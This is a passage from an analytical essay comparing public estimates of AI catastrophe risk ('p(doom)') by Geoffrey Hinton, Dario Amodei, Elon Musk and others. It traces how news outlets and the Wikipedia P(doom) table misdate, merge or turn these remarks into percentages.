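The figure that looks smallest therefore implies a rate about three times that at the low end of his 2024 range and 1.4 times that at the high end. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises the source of the last row, a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson in which Hinton gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years. The implied rate is very close to that in the Newsnight row, though catastrophic harm is a broader category.

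The assumption of a constant yearly risk fits Hinton's views badly. He is worried about systems more intelligent than people. The danger he has in mind is presumably small until somebody builds one, and could then become large very quickly. The date when such systems arrive therefore matters most, and he has moved it closer. In Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), an Argentine report on the Newsnight interview, he recalls that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. Infobae presents this as a timetable for the danger. Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, an Israeli report, describes what seems to be the same change as a revision of his forecast for machines smarter than people, which fits better with the rest of what he has said.

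The two figures can be consistent if most of the risk falls in the years just after those machines appear. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction in the first ten years, and an 11 percent chance in the next twenty if people survive the first ten, has a thirty-year figure of 20 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.89). That person could say "10 percent" on Newsnight and "10 to 20 percent" on Today without changing their mind. Hinton returned to the range in October 2026, when, according to ifeng, he told the Guardian that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades was 10 to 20 percent. If he also puts the risk over the next ten years at 10 percent, at least half of the total risk must fall in that decade.

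So the numbers alone don't show whether Hinton became more worried between 2024 and 2026. The shorter timetable is better evidence that he did, because he volunteered it and described it as a change. But in 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he admitted to Thompson that he was off by a factor of about three. The same error would turn his current ten-year timetable into thirty years.

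### What he thinks the numbers are for

Axios quotes Hinton as telling CNN, at the time of the Newsnight appearance, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and is "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios put the remark directly under his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The remark wasn't a retraction, since he had already said "wild guess" to CBS in 2025 and "gut feelings" to Thompson. About two weeks after Newsnight, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10 to 20 percent and called it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

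Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most vocal critic of the number. He claims there is a 0 percent chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, and in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) he says of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton agrees on that point. He replied, again on CNN, that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, which makes Huang's confidence misplaced too. He also pointed out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in fast development.

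This reply works against an estimate of zero, but less clearly against 1 percent, which he called very foolish on Newsnight. If nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, it is hard to see why 10 percent is reasonable and 1 percent is foolish. Hinton could answer that 1 percent is the bolder claim, since it means being 99 percent sure that things will turn out all right, and nobody has the evidence for that. But someone with no evidence can't be 90 percent sure either, so the argument leads back to the 50 percent he started from at METR. He lowered that figure to 10 to 20 percent there because of other people's opinions, so the range depends on how reliable those opinions are.

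In the Guardian interview, as ifeng reports it, Hinton said he used the number only to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. If somebody told you that a car had a 10 percent chance of rolling over, he said, you wouldn't get in. The comparison would also work with 1 percent or 30 percent. If the purpose of the figure is to make people take the danger seriously, its exact size doesn't matter much, which would explain why Hinton's has stayed the same while the event, the deadline and the technology have all changed.

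Two weeks after Newsnight, the economist Tim Harford took up Hinton's admission in the Financial Times and asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He turned to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting by tying predictions to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. That method can't test a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check the result. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, because people can observe those and perhaps learn from them about larger ones. The systems' forecasts of the chance that AI kills about a billion people are below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Hinton's range on Today was for a far worse event by about 2054, yet even its low end is more than twice as high as the 2050 forecast. The comparison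 can't show which is right, but it gives some idea of how much a gut feeling can differ from a forecast that someone has at least tried to tie to observable events.

According to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on what Hinton told the Guardian, he expects that a smaller disaster, a "Chernobyl", could come that year or the next, perhaps a worldwide blackout or an attack that stops the global payment system for a week. He doesn't regard himself as a doomer, and he thinks people would recover from such an event and that it might finally bring the world's leaders, except Donald Trump, to their senses. Many listeners would call a week without payments "catastrophic harm", the phrase attached to his 10 to 20 percent in the NDTV interview, but that week would make extinction less likely if he is right about its effect on politicians.

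## Dario Amodei's and Elon Musk's figures

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk run companies that build AI, so each is estimating a danger he may be helping to cause. Both have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe several times since 2023. Amodei's figures range from 10 to 25 percent and Musk's from 10 to 20 percent. Most compilations give each man a single row, which hides how much the event he was describing changed from one answer to the next.

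### Amodei's three answers

Amodei has given at least three figures in public, none with a deadline. Each time he contrasted a good outcome with a bad one, and the table gives both in his own words.

| Date | Interview | Bad outcome | Chance | Good outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech | "this will go wrong" | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "things will go really well" | His "guess", no number |
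| 6 October 2023 | The Logan Bartlett Show | "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | "everything goes fine" | 75–90% |
| 17 September 2025 | Axios AI+ DC Summit | "things go really, really badly" | 25% | "things go really, really well" | 75% |

Amodei gave the July 2023 answer in an interview with the journalist Jeremy Kahn at a conference in Utah. Oreskovic (2023) reported the interview the same day in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. When Kahn asked about existential risk, Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into three groups: bias and misinformation, which were already here; dangerous uses of science and biology, which might follow in a couple of years; and models that act on their own, which people might later find hard to stop. He put existential risk at "the extreme end" of the last group and advised against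 freaking out about it. Kahn then asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI, and Amodei gave the 10 or 20 percent figure in reply.

Kahn's second question was about AI as a whole, so "this will go wrong" could include a disaster with a biological weapon as well as a loss of control. The phrase also doesn't specify a minimum amount of damage. Amodei said it was "incumbent on us" to prevent the bad outcome, but he didn't make clear whether the 10 or 20 percent already allowed for such efforts, a distinction Pichai drew.

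On 26 September, Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) returned to the interview. Dating the interview from that article places it eleven weeks too late, just before the podcast on which Amodei gave his next figure.

The 10 to 25 percent figure that still appears in lists comes from that podcast, hosted by Logan Bartlett, who invests in software companies. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of dated quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes Amodei's sentence about a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) also quotes the other half of his answer, the 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine".

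Civilization-scale catastrophe includes extinction, but also a pandemic that kills a billion people or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The chapter list for The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023) separates extinction from catastrophe. "Will AI destroy humanity?" starts at 59 minutes and 25 seconds and lasts 35 seconds. "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts almost 39 minutes later and lasts just under three minutes. The 10 to 25 percent figure is not in the first of these chapters, though chapter titles are weak evidence of what a guest had in mind.

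Reports began to omit or change Amodei's description of the event almost at once. Liron Shapira of Doom Debates posted "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%" the day after the episode came out. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, quoted the civilization-scale wording that month. NewsBusters quoted it too, but its headline gave AI a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans", which narrows the event and keeps only the top of the range. TheBlaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* also had one in four and the destruction of humanity in its headline. It said Amodei had made the claim "earlier this week", though the episode was already weeks old.

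### "Really, really badly" and "destroys humanity"

On 17 September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, and then gave a 25 percent chance of a bad outcome and a 75 percent chance of a good one. He reportedly named three routes to the bad outcome: models that act autonomously, trade-offs over national security, and very bad effects on jobs.

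*Amodei on AI*, Axios' report of the conversation, explains the question as the probability that things go badly with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei himself used a different phrase. Axios' post sharing the exchange describes the question more loosely, as the probability that AI "ends in disaster". In that post and in ControlAI's collection, Amodei's sentence begins "I think there's a 25% chance". The headline of Axios' report drops "I think", which makes his opinion read a little more like a finding.

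Other outlets described the event in their own terms. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* gave that probability to AI that "could threaten job losses and security risks", but near the end the article gave 25 percent as the chance "of AI dooming us all". A reader of that article could think Amodei meant either unemployment or human extinction.

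Extinction would count as things going really, really badly, so Amodei's answer implies that he puts extinction at 25 percent or less, but nothing more exact. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that he gives 3 percent to extinction, 7 percent to a permanent loss of control that people survive, and 15 percent to lesser disasters in war, terrorism or the economy. He could honestly answer 25 percent in that case, or if he gave extinction 20 percent and everything else 5. Axios' explanation fits the second set of beliefs fairly well but overstates the chance of extinction in the first by a factor of about eight.

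Job losses widen the gap further, because a collapse in employment need not kill anyone. It is also unclear how severe the collapse would have to be to count as going "really, really badly". In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, with unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. At the summit he again warned of double-digit unemployment, and he spoke as if it were likely. "Really, really badly" therefore presumably means something worse, perhaps that governments fail to support the people who lose their work. He told VandeHei that retraining had "real limits", that governments would probably have to provide for some people, and that a tax on AI companies was a serious proposal.

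Amodei's two percentages add up to 100, as they did on Bartlett's podcast. They leave no room for a future in which AI cures several diseases and ruins several professions but otherwise leaves the world much as it was. He was probably dividing the future roughly in two for an audience. The 25 percent might well shrink if an interviewer offered him a middle category.

Amodei's figures were 10 or 20 percent in July 2023, 10 to 25 percent in October 2023 and 25 percent in 2025, but they don't all cover the same events. The July figure was for something going wrong. The October figure was for a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, which is a narrower event, so it should have been lower, yet its upper end was higher. He may have become more worried in those three months, but it seems more likely that he was picking round numbers both times. The 2025 figure is at the top of the October range,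 but it probably covers more outcomes because it includes jobs among the ways things could go badly, so he could have given both answers without changing his mind.

### Amodei without a percentage in 2026

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words, on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Amodei had described a similar event to Bartlett, but without the condition about intervention. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had warned for years about AI-assisted weapons and about powerful AI escaping human control.

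In the essay, Amodei comes close to refusing to give odds. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". AI might not advance as fast as he imagines, and some or all of the risks might never materialise. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with him about the uncertainty but objects that Amodei writes "autonomy" where he could have written "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not listen. The same objection applies to the phrase "really, really badly".

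ControlAI quotes another sentence of Amodei's from that month: "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". This could mean that he now puts the probability above 25 percent, or only that he thinks the danger is nearer in time. Journalists still used his old figures in September 2026, so the answer he gave at the Axios summit is apparently his latest.

### Musk's constant number

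Musk has given a probability more often than Amodei and has varied it less. A dash in the table means he is not known to have given a deadline.

| Date | Occasion | Event | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Remarks reported from London | AI killing everyone | – | "Above zero" |
| 2 November 2023 | Conversation with Rishi Sunak | AI "going bad" | – | 20% |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | AI ending humanity | – | 10–20% |
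| September 2024 | All-In podcast | A bad outcome | – | 20% (80/20) |
| October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | – | 10–20% |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Annihilation" | – | 20% |
| March 2025 | Interview with Ted Cruz | Killer robots annihilating humanity | 5 to 10 years | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | Launch of his Grok 4 model | AI being bad for humanity | – | "Most likely" good, no number |
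| February 2026 | Quotation in ControlAI's collection | People losing control of far more intelligent AI | – | "Foolish" to assume they can keep it, no number |

ANI's *There is an above-zero chance that Artificial Intelligence will kill us all* (2023) quotes the first of Musk's two answers from November 2023, and has him adding that he thinks "its slow", presumably a mishearing of "it's low". He gave the second the next day, speaking with Sunak, then the British prime minister, at the end of the government's AI Safety Summit. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says there's a 'not zero' chance of AI* (2023), he thought AI was likely to be "80% good and 20% bad". The article treats this as a 20 percent chance that AI goes bad, which fits his remark that the probability "is not zero percent". On its own, the phrase could also describe a technology with mostly good effects and some bad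 ones.

If Musk did say "low", he thought AI was less likely to kill everyone than to go bad, as he should have, since AI could go bad in many ways without killing everyone. Four months later, at a technology conference called the Abundance Summit, he dropped the distinction, saying that AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton on a chance of about 10 or 20 percent.

VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024), which relied on a Business Insider report, wrongly said that Hinton agreed with Musk, when Musk had agreed with Hinton. Hinton did not express agreement with Musk until the following year, on CBS. Musk had followed Hinton, whose public range already allows for other people's views, so the two men's rows in a list are not separate opinions.

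In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis interviewed Musk in Riyadh. Musk said AI would most likely be great, but that there was some chance, "which could be 10 to 20%", that it "goes bad". He didn't define going bad, but he may have been thinking of the end of humanity again, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reports that he also called AI "a significant existential threat" there. In its opening sentence, Quartz wrote that AI could go bad "by the end of the decade". That date probably comes from Diamandis's question, which mentioned an earlier prediction by Musk that AI could be as capable as eight billion people by then. Musk's prediction was about when AI could become that capable, and Quartz treated it as a date for AI to go bad.

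Musk's answer on Joe Rogan's podcast sounds the most reassuring, but the bad outcome he named is among the worst. ControlAI quotes him as putting a good outcome at about 80 percent, with "only 20% chance of annihilation". Like Amodei's, his two figures add up to 100 percent. Amodei's bad outcome could include many kinds of disaster, however, and annihilation is only one of them. Taken literally, Musk's figures leave no probability for futures in which AI does great harm and people survive it. ControlAI's quotation has a gap between the two figures, so he may have mentioned something else there.

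The interview with Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, a month later is the only one in which Musk gave a timeframe. As ControlAI quotes the exchange, Cruz asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk said, "20% likely, maybe 10%." Cruz asked on what timeframe, and Musk said, "5 to 10 years." The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* joins the two replies with an ellipsis, which makes Musk seem to volunteer the timeframe. Musk himself described the glass as "80 to 90 percent full", which he explained as an 80 percent likelihood of extreme prosperity for all.

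Five to ten years from March 2025 is 2030 to 2035. Musk may have meant either that robots could have killed everyone by then or that robots capable of it would exist. If the 20 percent applies to that period, this is the most alarming of his answers, because 20 percent within ten years implies a much higher yearly risk than 20 percent over a lifetime.

Musk, like Hinton, gave 10 to 20 percent, or just 20 percent, for several different events: AI going bad, the end of humanity at any time, and the end of humanity within about a decade. He may believe that AI going bad would kill everybody within a few years, and the split he gave Rogan is some evidence for that. The simpler explanation is that he has one number for the whole subject and repeats it whatever the interviewer asks. If so, a compilation loses little by printing the number once, but it would still mislead readers by attaching it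 to a specific event.

Musk gave no percentage in his later remarks. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that at the launch of Grok 4, Musk thought AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". In January 2026, according to ControlAI, he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. The next month he said he didn't think people would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

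Musk's two remarks of early 2026 together imply that he expects people to lose control of AI fairly soon. Many speakers would count that as doom, and by their definition his figure might be close to 100 percent. He evidently doesn't, since he has also told interviewers that prosperity is the most likely result. The Spectator questions how he can assign probabilities at all, because nobody could second-guess an AI more intelligent than all of humanity. Musk could reply that a rough guess is better than none, but the objection still counts against a figure that has stayed at 10 to 20 percent while he has become so sure that people won't be in charge.

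### How the lists print the two men

Wikipedia's row for Amodei gives 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025, and cites Axios' report from the summit. Amodei gave no range that day, and the report supports only the upper figure as his estimate. A June 2025 copy of the Wikipedia article, *P(doom)*, has "c. 10–25%" and cites Kevin Roose's New York Times article and Shapira's post, both from 2023. An editor apparently replaced the references after the summit but left the old range. The row now combines the range from one interview with the date of another, which makes it look like a recent and rather uncertain estimate.

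| Compilation | Amodei | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, June 2025 copy | c. 10–25% | c. 10–30% |
| Axios, September 2025 | 25% | "as high as 20%" |
| PauseAI, May 2026 copy | Just above one pull at Russian roulette | Below it |
| Axios, report on the extinction debate, September 2026 | 25% | "as high as 20%" |
| Axios, explainer on how AI could kill people, September 2026 | 10–25% | "around 20%" |
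| Wikipedia, November 2026 | 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025 | c. 10–30%, no date |

Axios hasn't been consistent about Amodei either. Its report from the summit mentioned that he had "been on the record" with 25 percent before, which omits the lower end of his 2023 range. A year later it published two articles on the same day with different figures. One quoted him giving the 25 percent figure and noted that he had said it the previous year. The other gave 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome", with no date. Each figure is a fair account of something Amodei said, but a reader who saw both could easily conclude that he had recently become less sure, or less worried.

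Musk's row on Wikipedia includes 30 percent, a figure that appears in no known statement of his. The row cites a Business Insider article about the Abundance Summit whose headline gives a 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, and at the summit he said about 10 or 20 percent. The June 2025 copy already had the 30 with the same citation, so the figure has been there for at least seventeen months.

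PauseAI may at first have listed a higher figure for Musk and replaced it after the Abundance Summit. An early version of its ranking, apparently from the winter after OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, placed his estimate higher than Amodei's and Bengio's, and a later version placed it lower than both. A Wikipedia editor could have combined the older figure with the new 10 to 20 percent to get 10 to 30. Or somebody may have read "20%" in the headline as approximate and allowed ten points on either side. Both explanations are guesses, and the citation supports neither.

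The extra ten points in Wikipedia's range for Musk change his order relative to Amodei. The midpoint of Amodei's 2023 range is 17.5 percent, and the midpoint of Musk's usual range is 15 percent. PauseAI's ranking places them on either side of Russian roulette, which carries a risk of about 17 percent with one bullet in six chambers. On Wikipedia, the midpoint of Musk's range is 20 percent, so a reader who compares midpoints there will think Musk is more worried than Amodei, but only because the range goes up to 30 percent, a figure Musk isn't known to have given.

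ControlAI avoids most of these faults by not summarizing anyone's view as a single number. It quotes Amodei's answers of October 2023 and September 2025 separately, each with its month, and does the same for Musk's exchanges with Rogan and Cruz, so a reader can see which words came with which figure. It is still a selection by campaigners, and it omits Amodei's 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well", although he gave it in the same answer, and Musk's remark to Cruz about the glass.

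### Candour or publicity

People tend to believe someone who admits that his own product might cause a catastrophe, because he seems to be speaking against his interest. The best evidence that Amodei and Musk mean it is that both voiced the fear before they had AI companies to promote. ControlAI quotes Musk in October 2014 guessing that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and Amodei in July 2017 saying he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Amodei also has a personal reason to want the technology to succeed. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within three or four years. Others think the warnings are publicity. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, argues that AI leaders gain by frightening investors, because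 a technology that could bring humanity to its knees must be very powerful, and the industry can then sell itself as the remedy. Amodei's host at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to him that a cynic would call Anthropic's sense of mission "all marketing". Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's September 2026 post as a calculated dose of fear, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The figures have not driven investors away. Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic made news in the same month as Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, and Musk gave his Riyadh answer while xAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $40 billion. The early statements make it hard to believe that either man invented the fear to sell software, but they don't support any particular figure, since neither man attached a percentage to them. A risk of 10 to 25 percent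 may also suit a seller, because it is high enough to make the product seem momentous but low enough that a customer can still feel sensible about buying it.

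## How the Wikipedia table is built

Volunteers build the Wikipedia table a row at a time, each using whatever source they have found, and later volunteers may change one cell without checking the rest of the row. Amodei's row pairs a range from one year with a date from another, and Musk's includes a number he isn't known to have given. The version of 29 November 2026 has 39 rows in alphabetical order, unlike PauseAI's list, which ranks people.

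### Pictures, job titles and footnotes

The table has six columns: name, picture, figure, date, notes and reference. The notes column describes the person. For example, the note on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes his past as a competitive player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, but does not include his definition of doom.

The table puts any information about the event, time horizon or condition in footnotes, which only 13 rows have. Thirty-one rows include a picture of the person. Four rows give a deadline for the catastrophe, those for 15, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's footnote reads only "Within the next 100 years." The other three also specify an event. Hubinger's does this clearly in one line, giving human extinction within the next decade, counting from 2026.

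A footnote can change what a figure means. Three people have the range 5–50%: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI. According to Aaronson's footnote, his answer depends on the definition of doom and covers any scenario in which people doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. His range therefore seems to be at least partly a range of definitions. Someone could be quite sure of 5% for one event and 50% for another and have the same entry. Legg's and Shear's rows have no footnote, so their ranges could equally well express uncertainty about a single event.

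Editors also keep the job descriptions more up to date than the figures, which makes a row look recently checked. Lina Khan is listed as a "former chair" of the Federal Trade Commission, although she was chair when she gave her 15 percent estimate. Editors changed LeCun's description from chief AI scientist at Meta in the 2025 versions to "previously" holding that job in the latest one, but left his percentage the same.

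The table's references are much better than those of most lists. Sixteen rows link to a video of the speaker or to the speaker's own post on X, and several of the video links start at the exact moment of the statement. The link for Hassabis opens a YouTube interview at 38 minutes and 50 seconds, so readers can hear his answer in less than a minute.

The article's opening paragraphs also include a warning that the predicted outcomes differ from person to person and that the time frame and conditions are often unclear. A paragraph after the table describes some critics' view that p(doom) is unhelpful as a measure of risk and is better treated as a social signal that the speaker belongs to a group that has thought seriously about the subject. The article had only one sentence of criticism in 2025, so editors have since taken the problem more seriously. But the warnings are general, and readers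 still have to find out which of the 39 figures are conditional.

### The date column

Copies of the article from March 2026 have no date column. Editors added one within the next eight months and had to find dates for about thirty existing rows. A typical Wikipedia reference contains two dates, the day the source was published and the day an editor accessed it, which follows the word "Retrieved". Three rows mistakenly list the access date, and three others have a different kind of mistake in the date column.

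| Row | Date in the table | Source of the figure | Probable origin of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 23 May 2025 | LessWrong interview, 2011 | Access date |
| Marc Andreessen | 19 June 2024 | New Yorker article, 11 March 2024 | Access date |
| Benjamin Mann | 22 July 2025 | Podcast episode, 20 July 2025 | Access date |
| Toby Ord | 8 October 2023 | *The Precipice*, March 2020 | Publication of a later news article |
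| Grady Booch | 7 December 2023 | Fast Company article, 12 July 2023 | Day and month swapped |
| Dan Hendrycks | 7 December 2023 | The same Fast Company article | Day and month swapped |

The two-day error in the date for Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, doesn't matter, but Legg's date is wrong by about fourteen years. He gave his figure in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind and three years before Google bought it. The company was then a small start-up, and nobody had built anything like today's language models. Because the table lists him as the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind and dates his answer to May 2025, readers will naturally conclude that a senior scientist at Google recently put the risk at up to 50 percent. He may well still think so, but his 2011 answer doesn't show whether he does.

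Ord's row cites an article by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which asked in its headline whether there is really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates one in six for all causes and one in ten for AI alone. The book came out in March 2020, three years before GPT-4. His 10 percent is one of the few figures in the table published before the public took much interest in the question, but the date in the table makes it look like a response to the events of 2023.

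Ord's row also has no footnote, so it leaves out two other parts of his estimate: the time horizon, which is a century, and the event, which is an existential catastrophe in his wide sense. ABC's headline had already narrowed that event to extinction.

The rows for Booch, Hendrycks and Jan Leike all come from an article by Clint Railey in Fast Company, published on 12 July 2023. Booch is an American software engineer, Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Leike works on alignment at Anthropic. Leike's row has the correct date, but the other two are dated 7 December, apparently because someone confused the British format, in which 12 July is 12/7, with the American one, in which it is 7/12. This small error would lead a reader comparing dates to think that Leike and Hendrycks spoke five months apart, when one article reported both.

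Nine rows have no date: Khan, Musk, Shear, Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the philosopher William MacAskill, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor. Editors could have given at least a latest possible date for most of them from references already on the page. For example, Newton and Yudkowsky also appear in the Fast Company article, and Yampolskiy's post on X is dated. Leaving the date blank is still less harmful than giving an access date, which readers might take as the start of a ten-year forecast.

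### Comparisons that became percentages

LeCun's "<0.01%" has the footnote "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The row cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024, which contains both the percentage and the comparison but doesn't quote LeCun. He seems to have made the comparison in a public debate in 2023. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a viewer's summary of that debate, describes him as putting the risk "as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid", but the wording is the viewer's, and the summary contains no percentage for him.

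TechRadar probably took the number from PauseAI. An early version of PauseAI's list included LeCun, with the remark "less likely than an asteroid". That version doesn't include Yampolskiy, the subject of TechRadar's headline, so it probably predates the article. PauseAI sorts its list by probability, so it needed a number to place LeCun.

TechRadar's article also closely resembles PauseAI's list. Both introduce LeCun as one of three "godfathers of AI" who works at Meta, and both illustrate doom with an AI takeover, a biological weapon and a nuclear war. TechRadar claims that nobody else comes close to LeCun's optimism, which is true of the people on PauseAI's list but not of those on Wikipedia's, which has Andreessen and Booch at zero. The article ends by referring readers to a list of other people's figures. LeCun isn't known to have given the percentage attributed to him. The two texts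 differ in one detail, the horizon for Hinton's 10 percent, which TechRadar gives as twenty years and PauseAI gave as thirty. Still, the most likely history is that LeCun made a remark about asteroids, PauseAI turned it into a percentage, TechRadar repeated the percentage, and a Wikipedia editor cited TechRadar.

"Less than 0.01 percent" is also not a very good translation of LeCun's remark. It means less than 1 in 10,000. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000,000, which is a hundred times smaller. At that rate, the risk would take roughly 10,000 years to reach 0.01 percent. If LeCun meant this century, he was far more dismissive than his row in the table indicates.

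In September 2026 LeCun used a different comparison. Axios reports that he considers any estimate a wild guess and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, so an editor who used his book to convert both remarks would get an upper limit a thousand times higher from this one than from the earlier one. The limit would be higher still if "nuclear Holocaust" included a war that killed hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity's prospects, since that is more likely. The difference doesn't show that LeCun has become more worried. Both times he was probably telling people to worry about something else, and neither remark was an attempt to estimate a probability.

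Booch's row survives the same test rather well. He compared p(doom) to the probability that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to a corner and suffocate him. The table has "c. 0%", with his comparison in a footnote. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the chance of finding them all in one chosen half is:

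P = (1/2)^N, with N ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶

Written out as a decimal, that number has about 8 × 10²⁵ zeros after the point before any other digit appears, and a corner would be less likely still, so zero is a fair summary. We can't tell from the number whether Booch was really that confident or was only joking about the question.

The ">0%" in Altman's and Hassabis's rows fits any probability above zero, including one in a billion and 99 percent. Altman's own phrase, "Big enough to take seriously", is vague but rules out one in a billion. The figure therefore contains less information than the words it replaced, and only the footnotes supply what is missing.

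An earlier editor had turned Altman's words into a much higher number. In June 2025 the Wikipedia article *P(doom)* listed him at ">50%". Its source was a CNN article from June 2016, which quoted him telling a technology forum the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". "Most likely" literally means more than half, but the remark was nearly ten years old and the table had no date column to show this. The row was gone by August. The table later listed Altman again with the new figure, citing an interview from October 2025.

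Inequality signs can also make one person's estimates seem inconsistent. The viewer's summary of the 2023 debate lists the physicist Max Tegmark at more than 10 percent, while Wikipedia lists him at more than 90 percent, based on a post from April 2025. He may have become much more pessimistic, or he may have believed the probability was above 90 percent all along, since that is also more than 10 percent.

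In August 2025, *P(doom)* listed Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, at 0 percent. A footnote explained that he doesn't regard human extinction as necessarily bad. Sutton could therefore think AI very likely to replace humanity and still answer zero, because he might not count that as a catastrophe. Andreessen's zero presumably meant that he didn't expect it to happen. Sutton's row disappeared before spring 2026.

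A copy of *P(doom)* from March 2026 lists −60 to −50 percent for Roko Mijic, who is known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI. A probability can't be negative, but Mijic had posted that his p(doom) was "negative 50%", and he may have meant that AI lowers the danger. If he thought humanity had a 60 percent chance of destroying itself without AI and a 10 percent chance with it, the difference would be −50 percentage points. He may also have been joking. Another copy from the same month doesn't include him, so an editor must have added or removed his row between the two.

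### Eighteen months of changes

Readers can track individual rows through copies that other websites stored between May 2025 and March 2026. The earliest, a copy of *P(doom)* from 18 May 2025, lists 21 people under the heading "Sample P(doom) values". Four weeks later the table listed 33 people, and the heading was "Notable P(doom) values".

The last column of the table below gives the median, the middle value when all the estimates are sorted by size. Ranges count as their midpoints and inequalities as their limits, so 10–25% is 17.5%, ">80%" is 80% and ">0%" is 0%. From August 2025, the median uses Hinton's public estimate of 10–20%. The March 2026 row leaves out Mijic.

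| Version | People | Rows with a footnote | Musk | Hinton | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | 21 | 6 | 10–20% | 10% to >50% | 17.5% |
| 16 June 2025 | 33 | 5 | c. 10–30% | >50% | 50% |
| August 2025 | 33 | 6 | c. 10–30% | 10–20% and >50%, labelled | 27.5% |
| March 2026 | 30 | 5 | c. 10–30% | 10–20% and >50%, labelled | About 24% |
| 29 November 2026 | 39 | 13 | c. 10–30% | 10–20% and >50%, labelled | 20% |

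The table's median almost tripled in four weeks and later fell most of the way back, but hardly any of this movement came from people changing their minds. Editors added twelve people between May and June 2025, which alone would have raised the median from 17.5 to 30 percent. The references for six of them have the same access date, 31 May, so a single editor may have added all six in one sitting. Those six estimates are all at least 35 percent. The rest of the rise came from changes to the entries for Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom had made a new statement. Editors removed the lower end of Hinton's range and changed Bengio's figure from 20 to 50 percent while citing the same article.

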